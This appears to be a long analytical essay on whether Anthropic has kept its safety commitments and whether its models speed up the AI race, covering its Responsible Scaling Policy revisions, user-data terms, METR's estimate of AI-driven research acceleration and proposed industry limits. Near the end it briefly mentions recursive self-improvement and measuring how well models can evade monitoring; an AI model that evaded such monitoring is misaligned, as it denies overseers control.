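In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy, with the frontier dispute as one of many complaints. He reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had also invested in Anthropic, had got the same impression as Moskovitz. He accused the company of working to weaken AI legislation in California, and its co-founder Jack Clark of misleading people about a New York bill. Clark had warned that smaller companies could be fined, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

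Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected to how Samin argued. He said leaders sometimes need to change their minds, so acting differently from what they said earlier is not enough to show deception. He wanted to know whether Samin meant untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, with companies in general or with people in general. He also found it hard to tell what Samin had evidence for and what he had inferred. One of Ngo's examples was the claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI, which could be a finding about staff, computing power or executives' time, or just the observation that both companies had products.

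Ngo was right about the mixing. Samin first presented a private remark by an Anthropic employee as a quotation, then removed it when a reader pointed out that it was Arnold's recollection of the remark. Samin also relied heavily on sources he would not name. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, replied that he had non-public information pointing the other way, which readers could not check either.

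Some of the accusations, however, rest on documents. In the first RSP, Anthropic said that it would define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It removed this statement in October 2024 without mentioning the removal in its announcement or list of changes. A later list mentioned the removal but attributed it to the wrong version.

Samin's best argument is that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, some of their revisions should have made the company more cautious, yet they consistently made it less so. This is good evidence that the company responds to incentives, but weaker evidence of dishonesty, since competition can also push honest people in one direction. At least one change did make Anthropic more cautious. In May 2025 it turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no proof that the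 risk was high.

### A written commitment, tested

The RSP is a better test of Anthropic's word than the frontier promise, because everyone can read it. Anthropic employees drew this contrast themselves when Oliver Habryka, who runs an organisation that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, complained to them about the broken frontier promise. They replied that whatever vague things people had said about the frontier, the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold them to it. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind them even if they were later tempted to break it.

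The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped what Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version it also applied when a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the second version, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

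One result is that protecting models from theft by hostile states is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It described those goals as "not hard commitments", the term Mowshowitz had used in 2024.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, gave a fuller defence. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the idea's main goals. Anthropic expected that its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure them against states by then without a pause, perhaps of years,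 or something close to one. He thought that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. The threat of a pause also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was below the threshold, which made the risk assessments less honest. He wished that the first RSP had not looked so much like a unilateral commitment.

Habryka agreed with much of this. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz also credited Anthropic with changing the policy openly before having to break it. His main answer to Kaplan was that a company whose commitment depends on its rivals should say so from the start. Doing so would also have given the rivals a better reason to join. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, added that the point of a commitment is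 that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. This is a strong reply because competition was the most predictable obstacle in 2023.

The escape clause raised doubt about whether Anthropic had really made a promise. In 2023 Hubinger scolded a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear, telling him that they were "very clear" in the text. In 2026 he said that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and had never claimed that Anthropic could not move them. Thomas said that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and said he was among those at fault. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy as an improvement on balance, but they also found that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

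The RSP therefore weakens Mowshowitz's advice from June 2024. He had told readers to rely on hard commitments and discount the rest, but the firmest commitment available lasted less than two and a half years. Writing it down still helped, because critics could show which sentence Anthropic had removed and when, which nobody can do for a conversation from October 2022.

### The pledge on user data

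Mowshowitz's post also praised Anthropic for what he described as a commitment not to train its models on users' data without explicit permission, though he worried that being the only company to do this put it at a large disadvantage. Anthropic had used the present tense, writing "We do not train" on such data without permission, and said that so far it had not trained on any. Mowshowitz had read a description of current practice as a commitment, though he warned readers in the same post to distinguish between the two. A reader also pointed out an exception in the terms, which let Anthropic use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models that enforced its rules.

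The practice lasted a little over a year. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms from opt-in to opt-out (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025). Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which was on by default (ICAI, *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, 2025). Anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and Anthropic would keep data for five years from those who allowed training, longer than before (Anthropic, *Updates to our consumer terms*, 2025).

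A setting that is on by default is a poor way to get explicit permission, so Anthropic abandoned the substance of what Mowshowitz had praised. But it told users about the change directly, applied it only to new or resumed chats, and let them refuse, whereas it gave Moskovitz and Gwern no such notice about advancing the frontier.

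## Whether a better model from Anthropic speeds up the race

Mowshowitz thought it was better to ask how far Anthropic's actions make the race "more on than it would have been anyway" than to ask what the company had promised.

The race effect is how much faster, or less carefully, rivals develop AI because of one company's release. Measuring it would mean comparing what the rivals did with what they would have done without the release. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model in October but launches it in September by cutting a month of safety testing. If it hurried because of Claude, the race effect is the earlier launch and the lost testing. The effect is zero if OpenAI hurried for some other reason, but an outsider would see the same launch in both cases.

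Claude 3.5 Sonnet sped up the race only if it put pressure on Anthropic's rivals and they still had room to work faster or less cautiously. They must also have responded by doing so, rather than by cutting prices or looking for other customers.

Mowshowitz didn't find it plausible that the model's effect on the race was "none at all", but he found "not all that much" reasonably plausible, and more so as the number of competitors grew. If OpenAI and the others were already going as fast as they could, a better model from Anthropic wouldn't speed them up. Still, he found it hard to believe that models like this one don't push people to go faster or make them worry a little less about safety. He mentioned an Anthropic employee who doubted that the company intensified the race. He also cited an opposing view from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who had called Anthropic "controlled opposition"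 that existed to frighten OpenAI's technical staff. Roon's quip is weak evidence, and even if the staff were frightened, they may not have changed their plans.

Mowshowitz had been more worried in March 2024. After the Claude 3 release, he wrote that it was "very clearly OpenAI's move" and that OpenAI was under much more pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, or at least something like a GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4o two months later, but GPT-5 took 17 months. That timing is consistent with OpenAI already moving as fast as it could, but also with it hurrying and running into technical trouble.

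### The model Anthropic held back

The best-known case of restraint is Anthropic's own. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Billy Perrigo reported that the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei feared that releasing it would trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so Anthropic kept the model for internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told him, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

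By February 2026, Amodei had said on a podcast that the world had probably "gained a few months" because Anthropic waited to release Claude, and that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting, NDTV reported. He saw no reason to keep waiting once another company had started the race, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

His estimate is about the most he can claim. If a summer release of Claude would have set off the same boom as ChatGPT, holding it back gained the world the few months until ChatGPT's release. The gain was smaller if a chatbot from a small, little-known company would have attracted less attention.

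Some people doubt that Anthropic's restraint gained anything. One participant in an online debate understood that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's employees, and guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration, though he or she gave this only about a 30% chance. If it is true, Anthropic may have sped up the race with a model it never released. Another participant replied that Anthropic could still deserve credit for its restraint even if OpenAI felt the pressure. This person ranked a company's options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: not building a model, building it in complete secrecy, letting competitors find out, giving public demonstrations, and releasing it to customers.

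The case shows that restraint by one company can be very expensive and gain little time when another is close behind. But it is a poor guide to June 2024, when the race was well under way and two rivals had models about as good as Claude.

### How rivals have responded

OpenAI's releases offer better evidence of what makes competitors act. Karen Hao's book on the company describes how GPT-3 excited researchers elsewhere in 2020. DeepMind put more resources into language models, but Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders weren't interested. After ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI laboratories, which then built Gemini. A technical advance persuaded researchers, but most executives acted only when a product became popular. Claude was not that popular in 2024, and Mowshowitz noted that its market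 share had "always been tiny".

Anthropic has since become much harder to ignore. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that works in a programmer's terminal, in February 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April and Google with Gemini CLI in June. This order would be expected if Anthropic was setting the pace, but OpenAI had worked on coding models since 2021, and both rivals may already have been developing these tools.

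AI progress sped up shortly after Anthropic released Claude 3, but new training techniques could explain this without competition. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, a month after the release, when the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models such as o1-preview and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Competition may still have led companies to adopt these techniques sooner.

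### Whether another competitor helps

The blogger bhauth argued that a strong competitor slows AI down. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, bhauth's defence of the Claude 3 release, looks at competition from an investor's point of view. If OpenAI alone has the best version of a world-changing technology, it can charge high prices in a huge market. If several companies have comparable versions, investors don't know which one will win and expect the winner to make less money, so they invest less. One reader objected that by this reasoning competition ought to produce worse products.

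Todd agrees that fierce competition keeps prices down, but by his figures the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Gemini, still grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. This growth makes it hard to believe that competition has left the industry short of money, though it doesn't refute bhauth's argument, because OpenAI might have grown even faster without competitors.

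Bhauth granted that having more companies at the frontier could reduce the chance of an agreement to stop, but thought no such agreement was coming anyway. That assumption was fair in 2024 but is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic are both proposing limits.

Anthropic defends building frontier models by arguing that safety researchers need them. In *Core views*, it said that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also said that researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow, and it expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it.

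These are good reasons for Anthropic to train a frontier model, but the reason to sell it is money. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that a frontier model in 2024 would cost about $1 billion. A company can't raise that kind of money for long without good products.

Amodei also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy Anthropic's safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish policies similar to the RSP. But Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". In 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which makes his warning look prescient.

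In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a training programme for safety researchers, made the broadest case against Anthropic, arguing that its founders had been speeding up AI since before they started the company. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 and pushed to scale as fast as possible while colleagues suggested going more gradually. In 2020 he, Kaplan and others published the scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with more data and computing power. Ellen thinks no other company was ready to train language models on that scale, so the founders could not excuse themselves by saying someone else would have done it. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

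Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has given the main reply. He argues that if research had gone more slowly, computer hardware would have kept improving, and companies could later have scaled up suddenly. Ellen answers that early scaling also increased demand for chips, which in turn increased supply.

Ellen is persuasive about the years before 2021, when very few people were scaling language models and each of them mattered. His case is much weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By then several large companies were spending heavily on scaling, and Ellen wrote that none of the Anthropic releases he listed, through October 2024, was a major advance on the state of the art.

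### AI that speeds up AI research

A better model can also speed up the race by helping its own developers. When Alex Albert of Anthropic presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the company's coding test, he wrote that everyone at Anthropic, from people who had never coded to senior engineers, now used Claude to write code that saved them hours. He said it was the first model he had seen change the "timelines" of some of the best engineers he knew, meaning their estimates of when AI would match humans. He also thought it was becoming clear that AI would write a large percentage of code within a year.

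Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called this "what recursive self improvement looks like in practice". Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, replied that it was people using powerful tools, and joked about the horrors of higher productivity. Trevor Levin, who also works on AI policy, complained that "recursive self-improvement" had lost its meaning. He said the term used to describe an AI that could improve itself on its own, but people now applied it whenever AI was useful for building AI.

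Mowshowitz agreed with Ball that higher productivity is good. He saw danger if improvements no longer needed human labour, or if the labour, time and computing power needed for each step fell faster than the steps got harder. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation is 30% harder than the last. If every generation also makes engineers productive enough to cut the work by 20%, the next one takes about 12.5 months and progress still slows slightly. If every generation cuts the work by half, the next three take 7.8, 5.1 and 3.3 months, so progress accelerates.

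In June 2024 Mowshowitz wrote "This is not the thing", but added that if the model had substantially accelerated engineering at Anthropic, "that is how it begins". Albert's anecdotes couldn't show whether it had, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them and Albert had a product to promote.

His forecast about code had come true at Anthropic by September 2026. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions that month. That was 15 months after his deadline, and Anthropic has good reason to use its own product, so the figure doesn't show that he was right about code in general by mid-2025. Code is also only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the same month, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development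 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

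METR's estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals could still speed up, at least by learning its research secrets.

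Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a far larger boost to the researchers. Suppose research ideas and extra computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one, research must contribute three. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour $L$ and experimental computing power $K$ matter equally to the rate of discovery $R$:

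$$R \propto \sqrt{L \times K}$$

If $K$ stays on its old path, tripling $R$ takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about twelve times. The figures are close, but the model is very simple and the reports are impressions. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, has argued that producing much more code need not speed up research proportionally, although some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding and can't be skipped, even instant coding would at most double the output.

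Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company's August risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The number mattered because the RSP sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

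Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that none of this surprised him. He now thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear. He notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased Anthropic models are included. A company can therefore speed up the race without advancing the public frontier, and even a firm promise about releases would not have prevented that.

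### Limits the companies might share

In 2024 Amodei described the industry to Perrigo as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back. An agreement could help, because a company gives up less by stopping if its rivals stop too. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" on their models and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November, endorses limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It also defends competition as a source of progress and protection against concentrated power.

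Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures, but he doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

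| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is less capable than o1 and o3, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same loss as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later, so a limit based on loss would have treated them as equals, even though the earlier model scored 130 on the index and the later one scored 140. Kaplan also warned that companies could shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and that a cap might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He prefers a combination of measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

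Both companies now accept that one developer's restraint is worth more when others match it, but neither has bound itself to a limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* pointed out in October that getting every frontier developer to agree would be hard. The developers would also have to trust each other's numbers. Each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check its measurements.
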